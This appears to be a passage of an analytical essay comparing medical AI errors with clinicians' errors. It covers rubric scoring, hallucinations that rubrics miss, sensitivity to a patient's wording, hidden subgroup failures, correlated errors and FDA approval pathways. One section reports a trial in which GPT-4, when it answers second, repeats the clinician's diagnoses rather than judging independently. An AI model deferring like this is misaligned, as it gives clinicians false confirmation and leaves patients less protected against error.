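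NOHARM also gives each system a combined score, in which a mild error counts 1, a moderate one 8 and a severe one 24. Wu and colleagues chose these weights from many combinations because small changes to them hardly affected the ranking of the models, not because they matched measurements of how much patients suffer. That is a sensible way to rank models, but a hospital can't use the weights to decide how many minor errors to accept to avoid a severe one. By these weights, the AI in the invented example does more harm than the clinician if the minor errors are mild, because a severe error then counts 24 times as much as a minor one. If the minor errors are moderate, a severe error counts only three times as much, and the AI does less harm.

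### Physicians on the same cases

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 American generalist physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases. They could use conventional resources but no AI for two cases, GPT-5.4 for another two, and anything they liked for the last two. The same grader scored their plans.

Physicians scored significantly higher when they could use AI, but the gain was modest, and they still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. Those who consulted GPT-5.4 exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case and often left out its good suggestions. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4.

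Strict grading may exaggerate the LLMs' lead. A doctor typing a plan may leave out that the patient should return if the fever gets worse, even if they would say so in the clinic, whereas an LLM can write out every precaution in seconds. The instructions asked both doctors and LLMs for complete plans, which reduces this problem but probably does not remove it. The comparison also uses the combined score, so a doctor could score lower than an LLM because of many small omissions without making more severe errors. The study is good evidence that AI helps generalists write more complete plans, but weaker evidence that generalists working alone would do more serious harm than an LLM.

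### Invented facts that a test can overlook

Like many other tests of medical LLMs, NOHARM grades answers against a rubric, a list of points prepared in advance. Rubrics are better suited to finding omissions than hallucinations (convincing but false statements), because experts can list what a patient needs but not every false statement an LLM might make.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often rubrics miss such errors. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to questions from three medical benchmarks and had another LLM insert a single error into each. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, made-up studies and drugs the patient should not take. The researchers scored the original and altered answers with each benchmark's own rubric. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, checked 117 of the pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error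 would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

On all three benchmarks, the original and altered answers most often tied. In one example, an answer recommending a hundred times the safe dose scored about the same as the original. HealthBench distinguished the two versions best, but it scored only 0.599 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Out of every 100 pairs, the original scored higher in only about 20 more pairs than the altered answer did.

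The rubrics often caught wrong treatments and failures to send a patient for urgent care, which the rubric writers could anticipate. The rubrics missed wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, such as an incorrect blood pressure target, much more often, although reviewers strongly agreed that those errors could change a patient's care.

Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. When they added each type of error to the rubric, the grader caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence but also flagged genuine studies as fabricated, especially recent ones. Searching for evidence on each claim caught about 78% of a sample of errors that the rubrics had missed, but also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, because nobody had verified that the original answers were error-free.

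Because the researchers planted the errors, their study measures how well rubrics detect hallucinations, not how often LLMs produce them. They did not test NOHARM, whose rubrics list harmful actions as well as appropriate ones. But NOHARM could have a similar weakness, because it penalises harmful advice only if the advice matches a listed action, and it gives half credit for the right drug at a different dose. So a dangerous dose that nobody had listed might raise a system's score. Missing such errors would be another reason, besides strict grading, why most of NOHARM's severe errors are omissions.

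### Answers that change when the facts do not

LLMs sometimes give different advice when someone rewords a case without changing the medical facts. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote cases to change or remove the patient's gender, or to make the patient sound more emotional or less certain. Ten physicians and five LLMs decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The researchers scored the answers against the majority view of three physicians on the original version.

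On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the reference answer 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. When the patient's language became more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points. A test using only the original cases would have shown GPT-4o to be about as accurate as the physicians and would not have detected this drop.

The rewriting may have changed the medical meaning, since a frightened patient may really be sicker, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases in which most physicians gave the same advice on both versions. GPT-4o lost an average of 3.6 points across the four kinds of rewriting, and the two least stable models lost 13 and 14. The physicians' accuracy barely changed, but this doesn't show that they are steady, because the researchers had selected cases on which physicians' advice was stable.

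All five models are now old, but Wu and colleagues found the same weakness in the newer systems they tested in 2026. Every system did worse on the altered NOHARM cases than on the originals, even though specialists had confirmed that the alterations didn't change the right advice. Performance fell less for the clinical tools than for the general-purpose LLMs.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added a short demographic description to questions without changing the clinical facts. The models' answers changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). For MedGemma, a medical model from Google, 47 of the 68 changes with a clear direction were towards more aggressive care. The descriptions were deliberately artificial, so the 20.3% does not estimate how often this would happen in a clinic.

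Doctors are inconsistent too, as Garland found when readers saw the same chest X-rays twice. If that inconsistency is random, it affects all patients alike. An LLM that reacts to gender or tone makes extra errors on particular people, such as those who describe their symptoms anxiously. Many of these errors would be fairly minor. Gourabathina and colleagues found that most of the LLMs recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and that rewording the patient's message often made this worse. An unnecessary appointment does much less harm than a missed emergency, but a chatbot with millions of users could cause a great many unnecessary appointments.

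### Failures hidden in a good average

An AI system can also do well overall but fail on a group of patients that nobody thought to examine separately. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the software's errors noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

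| Patients with a collapsed lung | Share of cases in the test | Software's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain (already treated) | 80% | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 |
| All | 100% | 0.87 |

The software had apparently learned to recognise the drain as well as the disease. Its average score was respectable because most patients in the test had already been treated, but a hospital would want it to find the untreated patients, whose lives may be in danger. Weighting every missed case equally would have favoured software that was good at finding patients who had already been treated.

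Someone found this failure by examining the errors one by one. Oakden-Rayner (2021), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, did the same for an AI system that detects hip fractures. On 400 X-rays, the system outperformed five radiologists (AUC 0.994 versus 0.969) and misread only 2.5% of the images. But it misread three of the six images that showed badly deformed joints or Paget's disease, which changes the structure of bone. Six images are too few to estimate an error rate, but three errors among them are enough reason for a hospital to check such patients carefully.

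The same system also failed at a different hospital. It found 95.5% of fractures in Adelaide, where the researchers developed it, but only 75% at Stanford with the same cut-off. Its AUC at Stanford was still 0.98, so it could still rank the images well, but its scores had shifted, which made the Adelaide cut-off unsafe there. A new cut-off would have largely fixed this, but the hospital would have had to know that it needed one.

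Hidden failures are especially troubling if they affect people who already get worse care. Suppose 1,000 people have a disease, 100 of them from a disadvantaged group. Clinicians find 85% of cases in both groups. An AI system finds 93% of cases among the other 900 people but only 60% in the disadvantaged group.

| | Missed by clinicians | Missed by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group (100 sick people) | 15 | 40 |
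| Everyone else (900 sick people) | 135 | 63 |
| Total | 150 | 103 |

The AI misses 47 fewer people overall and would easily pass a test of average sensitivity, but it more than doubles the chance that someone in the disadvantaged group is missed. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) lists underdiagnosis of particular groups among the known failures of medical imaging systems that do well on average. Clinicians' averages can hide similar problems, such as the strokes emergency departments miss in dizzy patients.

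Researchers can check for this only if they know which group each patient belongs to, and the records are often incomplete. Oakden-Rayner could not obtain race or ethnicity data for the Adelaide patients, so the hip fracture audit could not test for differences between those groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that some failures depend on characteristics of the image itself, which even complete clinical records would not include.

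Software can help by sorting images into clusters and looking for clusters with many errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version of this on the images of collapsed lungs. A drain was visible in 17% of the images in the cluster with many errors and 84% of those in the cluster with few. That difference would have given an auditor a strong clue that the errors were linked to missing drains. The same method did not find useful groups in a set of bone X-rays.

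### Equal numbers of misses, unequal harm

A Danish study of chest X-rays is a rare direct comparison of how serious AI's and radiologists' misses are. In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), Louis Plesner's team tested whether a commercial tool could clear normal X-rays without a radiologist. Of 1,961 patients, 1,231 had an abnormal X-ray. The radiologists' original reports had missed 158 of these, a sensitivity of 87.2%. The researchers set the AI's cut-off so that it also missed 158, and a chest radiologist graded every miss without knowing whether it came from the AI or a report. The grader classed a miss as critical if, for example, it would have made them phone the referring doctor at once or insist on a follow-up scan.

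| Severity of the miss | AI | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 158 | 158 |

The AI had the same sensitivity as the reports but made almost twice as many critical misses, a statistically significant difference. It had 13 more critical misses, 7 more significant ones and 20 fewer insignificant ones. It therefore did more harm under any weighting that counts worse misses more heavily.

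With a more cautious cut-off, giving a sensitivity of 95.4% or more, the AI made no more critical misses than the radiologists' reports. At 95.4%, it would have missed about 57 abnormal X-rays in total, so it matched the radiologists on critical misses only when it missed about a third as many abnormal X-rays overall. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) quotes Plesner's conclusion that AI that automatically reports normal X-rays "has to be more sensitive than the radiologist".

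This caution had a relatively small downside. At a sensitivity of 98%, the AI had fewer critical misses than the reports and still cleared 385 of the 730 normal X-rays, about a fifth of all X-rays in the study. A radiologist would read the rest as usual, so a false alarm would only mean that the AI saved no work on that patient. The advantage would be much harder to achieve if each false alarm led to a biopsy.

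Like the tools in Plesner's earlier study, this one was given only the image. According to Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads*, the researchers think this may be why its misses were worse. A radiologist who knows that a patient has lost weight, for example, will look harder for a tumour.

One radiologist graded all the misses, and another might have drawn the line between critical and significant differently. The researchers also identified the safe cut-offs using the same X-rays they used to measure the results. The failure of the hip fracture system at Stanford shows why a hospital should not simply copy those cut-offs. Still, a larger study, *Large-Scale Study on AI’s Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs*, supports these findings. It covered 14,057 outpatients, and the AI tool cleared about 20% of X-rays, missing significant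 findings in 0.06% of cases and no critical ones.

AI can also catch harmful misses by radiologists. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software findings differed from 5,289 of 25,104 radiology reports. An outside radiologist reviewed all the discrepancies and found that 47 reports, or 0.2% of all reports, had left out something that mattered to the patient. The other 99% of discrepancies were either the software's mistakes or findings of no clinical importance. However, the reviewer spent an average of about three seconds on each case and may have dismissed some real misses.

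### Errors no clinician would make

The hip fracture system also missed a break in which the bone had moved far out of place. Oakden-Rayner calls this an "inhuman" error, since a doctor would be very unlikely to miss it. On severely displaced fractures as a group, the AI did better than the radiologists. Its AUC rounded to 1.0, compared with 0.946 for the radiologists. A hospital that rejected the system because of this one mistake might miss more fractures.

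Missing an obvious fracture does not seem worse in itself than missing a subtle one. A patient whose broken hip goes untreated suffers just as much either way. Someone could argue that patients are entitled to at least the care any competent doctor would give, and that only missing the obvious fracture violates this. That may be a good reason to compensate the patient or blame somebody, but a hospital trying to prevent injuries has no reason to prefer two subtle misses to one obvious miss if each would do the same damage.

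There are better practical reasons to worry about inhuman errors. Hospitals have built their safety checks around the mistakes people make, so staff know to look twice for a hairline fracture but may not think to check whether the software has missed a bone broken in two. A strange error can also be a sign of a wider fault in the system. Oakden-Rayner suspected that the system relied too heavily on one curved line on the inner side of the hip, which can look intact even when the bone is badly displaced. If so, it would miss other fractures of the same kind, though one case is not enough to establish this.

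However, an absurd mistake can be easier to catch than a plausible one if someone checks. Any doctor who looks at the X-ray will see a badly displaced fracture that the AI missed, and the radiologists in the French mammography experiment were better at dismissing the AI's more obvious false alarms. An invented study or a missing step in a treatment plan is much harder to notice, because the answer still looks complete.

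The harm from an inhuman error therefore depends heavily on the AI's job. Suppose that 10 of the 20 severe errors in the invented example are absurd and 10 are plausible, and a clinician who checks the AI's output catches 9 of the absurd ones and 3 of the plausible ones. Eight severe errors would reach patients, compared with 10 if the clinician worked alone and 20 if the AI did.

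## Whether AI and clinicians fail on the same patients

A clinician and an AI system can correct each other's errors only on cases that one of them gets right. Suppose a clinician misdiagnoses 100 of 1,000 patients, and a hospital can choose between two AI systems to check the diagnoses. Each system also misdiagnoses 100 patients, so both are 90% accurate. The first is wrong about the same 100 patients as the clinician and would catch none of the clinician's errors. The second is wrong about 100 different patients. It would question all 100 of the clinician's errors but also 100 correct diagnoses, and someone would have to work out which diagnosis was right in each case.

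### Counting shared errors

Amoei and colleagues propose that before a hospital adopts an LLM, it measure on its own cases how often the LLM and clinicians fail on the same ones. Clinicians record their diagnoses and plans without seeing the LLM's answers, and a fixed version of the LLM works from the same information. Assessors then mark both sets of answers against a reference standard chosen in advance, which sorts the cases into four groups. Their hypothetical example has 1,000 cases.

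| | AI right | AI wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| All | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The AI could correct the clinician on 80 patients and mislead the clinician on 60. Both were wrong about another 15, the shared errors. The clinician's error rate is 9.5% and the AI's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, meaning that the AI was no more likely to be wrong when the clinician was, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases, or about 7 patients. The actual number, 15, is 2.1 times as high.

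The overlap has a small effect overall. The AI was still correct on 80 of the 95 patients whom the clinician got wrong, compared with the 88 expected if their errors were independent. With the overlap, there are about eight fewer possible corrections per 1,000 patients. It would matter much more if those eight were emergencies, which is why Amoei and colleagues want a separate, stricter limit for cases that could end in serious harm.

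### A rule that few audits could pass

Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting an AI system if shared errors are more than 1.2 times as common as they would be if the AI and clinicians erred independently. In their example, the limit is 0.855%, or between eight and nine cases in 1,000. The 15 shared errors give a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 2.5%, which is entirely above the limit, so the system fails. If the interval includes the limit, the audit is inconclusive, and the hospital has to assess more cases or restrict how it uses the system.

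An AI system whose errors were independent of the clinician's would rarely pass an audit of this size, because the whole interval has to lie below the limit and shared errors are too rare to estimate that precisely. With three shared errors in 1,000 cases, the interval still reaches 0.88%, so the system passes only if the audit finds two or fewer. Independent errors would produce seven shared errors on average, and the chance of finding two or fewer would be about 3%. Nearly all the other audits would be inconclusive.

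With 20,000 cases, the same system would pass 60% of the time. Few hospitals could review that many, since Korom and colleagues needed 108 physicians to rate 5,666 visits in Nairobi. Accepting up to twice the expected rate would help, but a system with independent errors would still pass only about 43% of 1,000-case audits. Hospitals that use the same AI could combine their cases, but they might then miss one hospital where the overlap was unusually large.

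Amoei and colleagues knew of no published audit that reports the four counts for unaided clinicians and a fixed version of an LLM on a hospital's own cases. In other settings, researchers have usually found more overlap than they would expect if the errors were independent.

### Why errors coincide

Software engineers encountered this problem decades ago. Amoei and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their faults had been unrelated.

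One explanation is that some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients in the audit are hard to diagnose. The clinician is wrong about 41% of them and 6% of the rest, while the AI is wrong about 30% of them and 5% of the rest. If their errors are independent within each group, both will be wrong about 12.3 of the hard cases and 2.7 of the others on average. The total is 15, as in the example, even though the clinician and the AI have no fault in common.

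LLMs could also have learned clinicians' mistakes, since they train largely on text that people wrote and may pick up the same misleading rules of thumb. The four counts cannot distinguish these learned mistakes from errors on cases that are hard for both. A hospital could send hard cases to a specialist, whereas correcting a learned mistake would require changing the LLM.

Difficulty is probably not the only reason errors coincide. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems that recognise speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of text. On all 11 datasets, the three systems tested all got the same item wrong more often than they would have if their errors were independent. For difficulty alone to explain this, about a quarter of the items would have to be roughly 3.5 times as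 hard as average. Some of the faces that every system got wrong were easy for people to label.

### Physicians and LLMs on 2,133 written cases

The largest comparison of physicians' and LLMs' diagnostic errors comes from Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They took 2,133 written cases and 40,762 physician responses from an online platform for medical professionals. They gave the same cases to five LLMs, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

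The LLMs left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In 30% to 38% of those cases, a single physician had named it. Physicians could therefore correct many of the LLMs' errors, even though four of the five LLMs outperformed the average physician.

The errors were not independent, however. Physicians named the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, so they did noticeably worse on the cases that the LLMs missed. For the LLM with the fewest misses, the figures imply that it and the physician both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with 17% if their errors had been independent. This ratio of 1.4 would fail the 1.2 rule. It also understates the overlap when compared with the 2.1 in the hypothetical audit, because error rates this high keep the ratio from going much above 2, whereas in the audit it could have reached 10.

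Zöller and colleagues also found that when a physician and an LLM were both wrong, they were less likely to put the same wrong diagnosis first than two LLMs were. A hospital can see that something is wrong when the two answers differ, but identical wrong answers look like confirmation. The four-way count treats both cases as a shared error.

A second LLM may be a poor check on the first because both may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Random guessing would produce agreement a third of the time, but two closely related models from Meta agreed 97% of the time. More accurate models also tended to agree more on their errors, so replacing both LLMs with better ones might not make their errors more independent.

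Adding an LLM helped less when the physicians were already working as a group. Zöller and colleagues combined the answers of five physicians, who as a group missed the correct diagnosis in 22% of cases. The LLMs named the correct diagnosis in 17% to 32% of those cases, compared with 31% to 51% of the cases a single physician missed. A hospital where several doctors discuss each difficult patient should expect an LLM to catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

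The platform's editors chose cases partly for their educational value, which probably left out both very rare diseases and routine complaints. Zöller and colleagues think the benefit they found is probably an upper limit on the benefit in practice. The LLMs are also at least two generations out of date, and current ones would miss fewer diagnoses.

An AI can make fewer errors without sharing fewer of them with clinicians. When one of the commercial systems that Toups and colleagues studied improved, only about 10% of the improvement came from items that the other two systems had got wrong, although such items made up 27% of those it could have improved on. Suppose an update to the AI in the hypothetical audit cuts its errors by a third, from 75 to 50, but all 25 corrections are on patients whom the clinician had already diagnosed correctly. The AI would still catch the same 80 of the clinician's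 errors.

Amoei and colleagues warn that an update could even make an AI system complement clinicians less well, if its errors shift towards the patients clinicians find hard. They want hospitals to repeat the audit after every significant change. But the ratio alone could mislead them. In the example just given, it would rise from 2.1 to 3.2 although no patient was worse off, so hospitals should also check the number of shared errors.

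### Cancers that two radiologists missed

Scans that are hard for radiologists also seem harder for AI. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied 729 Australian women with breast cancer whose earlier mammograms had been read as normal by two radiologists. Experts who reviewed the earlier images judged that the radiologists had missed a visible cancer in about a quarter of the women.

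| | Missed cancers found | Other cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| First AI model | 83% | 90% |
| Second AI model | 80% | 87% |

If the AI models' errors had been independent of the radiologists', the two columns would be about the same. Instead, the models were roughly 1.6 times as likely to miss a cancer that the radiologists had missed. Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked two radiologists to mark where each cancer was. The first model missed 4.5% of cancers when the two radiologists' marks matched almost perfectly and 9.2% when they matched poorly.

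Jiang and colleagues conclude that adding AI to two radiologists could find more than 80% of the cancers that screening now misses. That figure may be too high, because the first model also found about 89% of the cancers that the experts could not see at all on the earlier mammograms. This would be very surprising if the model analyzed those mammograms, so it may have analyzed later ones, on which the cancers were easier to see. The comparison between the columns is better evidence than the percentages. Finding a cancer is also not enough if specialists dismiss the AI's warning, as they often did in Warren and colleagues' British study.

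### How a second opinion loses its independence

An AI system and a clinician that make different errors when working separately may make the same errors after one has seen the other's answer. This can happen because clinicians tend to accept wrong advice, or because an LLM follows the clinician.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American clinicians a version of GPT-4 set up to work with them on written cases. In one group, the LLM answered first. In the other, clinicians pasted in their own answers along with the case, and the LLM gave a second opinion. It was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the clinician's answers.

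After the trial, the researchers checked 29 cases from each group. The LLM's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains that the researchers compared both sets of LLM answers with diagnoses from clinicians who had worked alone, so the 3% is roughly how often the lists would match without either influencing the other.

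The percentages represent 14 cases against one, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Repeating a clinician's diagnoses is not necessarily a mistake, since some of them will be right, and the researchers did not report how often the LLM repeated wrong ones. Clinicians' overall scores were also similar whether the LLM went first (85%) or the clinician did (82%), and both were higher than the 75% that clinicians scored without AI. The LLM's second opinion was still useful, but a clinician would have been wrong to treat its agreement as independent confirmation.

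A hospital could avoid this by hiding the clinician's answer from the LLM and the LLM's from the clinician. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a judgement first, and that an independent second clinician settle any disagreement. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure of this kind on more than 41,000 recorded judgements from ten datasets, including four medical ones covering skin cancer and colonoscopy. If the first person and the AI agreed, their answer stood. Otherwise, a second person who had seen neither answer decided.

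In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The table shows what happened when the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | Person who sees the AI's advice | Independent second person |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with the AI when it is right | 34% | 71% |
| Rejects the AI's answer when it is wrong | 80% | 47% |

The independent procedure did better overall because the AI was right in most of the disagreements. In 1,000 cases, the AI would be right in about 210 disagreements and wrong in about 130. Sending these disagreements to a second person would produce about 78 more correct answers where the AI was right and about 43 fewer where it was wrong.

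The 47% is another sign that people and AI find the same cases hard. The first person had got all of these cases right, yet the second was wrong about more than half. The procedure therefore does worst when the AI is wrong, and it could do more harm than ordinary advice if the AI's errors were unusually dangerous. It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Berger and colleagues combined judgements that people had already made, so nobody in the study worked this way.

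Clinicians also tend to make errors on the same patients as each other, so the fair comparison for an AI checker is a second clinician. Toups and colleagues analysed how two dermatologists and two AI models had classified 656 photographs of skin lesions, using biopsies as the reference standard. The two dermatologists were right or wrong together more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. The same was true of the two models, but the effect was smaller. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people working without AI were right 67.8% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of three people would have been right 75.6% of the time, but it was right 70.5% of the time.

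Zöller and colleagues likewise found that adding one of the two best LLMs to a group of physicians improved the group's diagnoses more than adding another physician did. An AI system can fail Amoei and colleagues' test of independence and still be a better second reader than another clinician.

### The same fault in every hospital

Hospitals that buy the same AI system share its errors. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of having a blind spot for a particular type of patient, such as people with an unusual form of heart attack. If every hospital relies on its own clinicians, and their blind spots are unrelated, about ten hospitals will have this blind spot. If all the hospitals rely on one AI model with the same 1% chance, either none of them will have it or all of them will.

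| | Independent clinicians | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals with the fault | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that no hospital has it | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that all 1,000 have it | Practically zero | 1% |

If each hospital sees 50 such patients a year, the clinicians will mishandle about 500 of them. The shared model will probably mishandle none, but there is a 1% chance it will mishandle 50,000. Comparing average error rates would show no difference between the two arrangements.

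If a fault in a shared model and separate faults at a few hospitals harm the same expected number of patients, someone who cared only about that number would be indifferent between them, but there are good reasons to worry more about the shared model. When only ten hospitals have a fault, a patient can get a correct second opinion at almost any other, and doctors elsewhere may notice the mistake, but when every hospital has it, another hospital's AI will repeat the error. A health service may also be able to treat 500 patients who were diagnosed late but not 50,000.

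The example exaggerates the difference, because clinicians in different hospitals learn from the same textbooks and guidelines and can also make the same mistakes. In the trial Newman-Toker cites, for example, clinicians usually misdiagnosed a treatable form of vertigo.

Hospitals that buy AI from different companies may still get systems that fail on the same patients. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that different systems trained on the same data often fail the same people. Medical algorithms rely disproportionately on data from a few large hospitals in California, Massachusetts and New York, according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023). Several companies' products could therefore all fail on the kinds of patients those hospitals rarely see.

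Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that it can make decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for each decision-maker alone. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) replies that most objections to monoculture are weaker than they seem. That paper is mainly about hiring, and one of its central arguments is that a shared algorithm does not leave more people without jobs, because the number of jobs stays the same.

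That argument doesn't apply to medicine. Employers have a limited number of jobs to fill, but a correct diagnosis for one patient doesn't prevent a correct diagnosis for another. Hedden and Raghavan accept that when the number of places is not fixed, a person is more likely to succeed somewhere if different algorithms make the decisions. This applies to a patient seeking several opinions.

They also argue, with much more relevance here, that a fault in a single algorithm may be easier to find and remove because the outcomes all trace back to one source. Ten hospitals with separate blind spots might each see too few of these patients to notice a problem, and each would have to retrain its own staff. If 1,000 hospitals pooled their results from one model, the pattern would be much easier to see, and the manufacturer could correct the fault everywhere with one update.

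How much this helps depends on how quickly someone finds the fault. Suppose a blind spot among one hospital's clinicians lasts five years, while a fault in the shared model lasts three months. On average, the clinicians' blind spots would add up to 50 years of faulty care across the ten hospitals, and the shared model's fault to 2.5 years, although there would still be a 1% chance of 250 years of faulty care within those three months. If nobody noticed the model's fault for five years, the average would be 50 years for both. Few hospitals seem to check their algorithms closely enough to count on finding a fault in three months.

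An update can also introduce a new fault everywhere at once. When Amazon improved its software for judging the sentiment of text, the new version corrected errors on 78 items that two competitors also got wrong, according to Toups and colleagues. But it made new errors on 78 other items that both competitors were already getting wrong, so the number of items all three got wrong did not change. Hospitals could reduce this risk by installing updates in stages, if the first few hospitals check the results before the rest follow.

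## What regulators require

A regulator or an approved assessor must usually allow an AI system sold as a medical device onto the market before a hospital can buy it. Under American, European and British law, the general test is whether the system's benefits outweigh its risks. None of these laws requires it to be free of errors or to match a clinician. Clinicians' error rates matter only if the manufacturer or the regulator chooses them as the comparator, and they often choose a different one.

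### The American test and its comparators

US law requires reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective. Under FDA regulations, a device is safe if valid scientific evidence shows that its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended. It is effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the people it is meant for. An AI system that makes more mistakes than specialists could meet this test if it reached patients whom no specialist would see. A system could also fail the test despite making fewer mistakes than specialists, if its mistakes were much more dangerous than theirs.

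According to DataGuidance, the evidence a manufacturer needs depends on the route to market, which depends on the device's risk and on whether a similar device is already on sale.

| Route | Which devices | Usual comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket notification, or 510(k) | Those similar to a device already on sale | The earlier device, called the predicate |
| De Novo | Low to moderate risk, with no suitable predicate | A performance goal fixed in advance, or clinicians with and without the device |
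| Premarket approval | High risk | Whatever shows safety and effectiveness directly, often existing care |

The last column describes common practice, and the FDA can ask for other evidence on any route. The first row matters most because more than 96% of AI-enabled devices reach the market through 510(k), according to an American Hospital Association estimate reported by 24x7.

A 510(k) applicant has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to the predicate, which means roughly that it has the same purpose and is as safe and effective. The applicant doesn't have to measure clinicians' performance again, so how demanding the baseline is depends on how well the predicate performed compared with clinicians. Small losses in performance could also build up over several generations of devices, as they can when researchers compare each new system only with the previous one.

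For software that advises clinicians, manufacturers often test the same clinicians with and without it. The FDA authorized OsteoDetect, which marks possible wrist fractures on X-rays, through its De Novo route in 2018. Its developer had 24 clinicians read 200 cases both ways. With the software, their average sensitivity rose from about 75% to 80% and their specificity from about 89% to 91%. This standard requires clinicians to perform better with the software than without it, but it doesn't measure whether the software alone is better or worse than a clinician. A fairly inaccurate system could pass if its users ignored most of its mistakes.

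### IDx-DR and a goal fixed in advance

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI system for diagnosing a disease. It uses photographs of the retina taken in a primary care clinic to detect whether a person with diabetes has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Nobody has to check the result before the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist or tells them to come back in a year.

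Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. The reference standard was the judgement of a specialist reading centre, which had better photographs than IDx-DR did and also had scans of the retina's layers. The performance goals were sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 82.5%. In total, 819 people had both a grade from the reading centre and a result from IDx-DR.

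| | What the goals would allow | Trial result |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease whom the system missed (of 198) | About 30 | 25 |
| People without it whom the system referred (of 621) | About 109 | 65 |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.4% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 89.5% |

IDx-DR exceeded both goals, but the sensitivity result was less certain. The sites deliberately recruited extra people likely to have the disease. After correcting for this, Abràmoff and colleagues put sensitivity at 87.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be a few points below the 85% goal. Another 33 people got no result because their photographs weren't good enough. Abràmoff founded the company that made IDx-DR, but fixing the goals beforehand and using an outside reading centre limited the room for bias.

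The trial did not compare IDx-DR with clinicians, so it cannot show whether the system was better than an eye doctor. Other research suggests it would be, at least at finding disease. In a small 2002 study by Lin, Blumenkranz and colleagues, ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly identified only 34% of those whose photographs showed they needed a referral. But they raised no false alarms, whereas IDx-DR referred about one in ten people without the disease. A rule that AI must match ophthalmologists at both finding disease and avoiding false alarms might have rejected a system that found far more disease than they did.

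No examination was probably the more relevant comparison. The FDA noted at the time that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year. If half of 100 people with the eye disease miss their annual examination, even a perfect examination would find only 50 cases. A system that detects 87% of cases would find more if it reached at least 58 of those 100 people.

The FDA also created a new category for software like IDx-DR. Later systems, such as EyeArt in 2020, could then use IDx-DR as their predicate, the baseline for comparison.

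### The evidence behind authorised devices

IDx-DR had unusually good evidence. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the FDA's public summaries of 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the summaries described only retrospective studies, which use data collected before the study began. Such studies can measure how well software reads old scans, but not how clinicians respond to it or what happens to patients.

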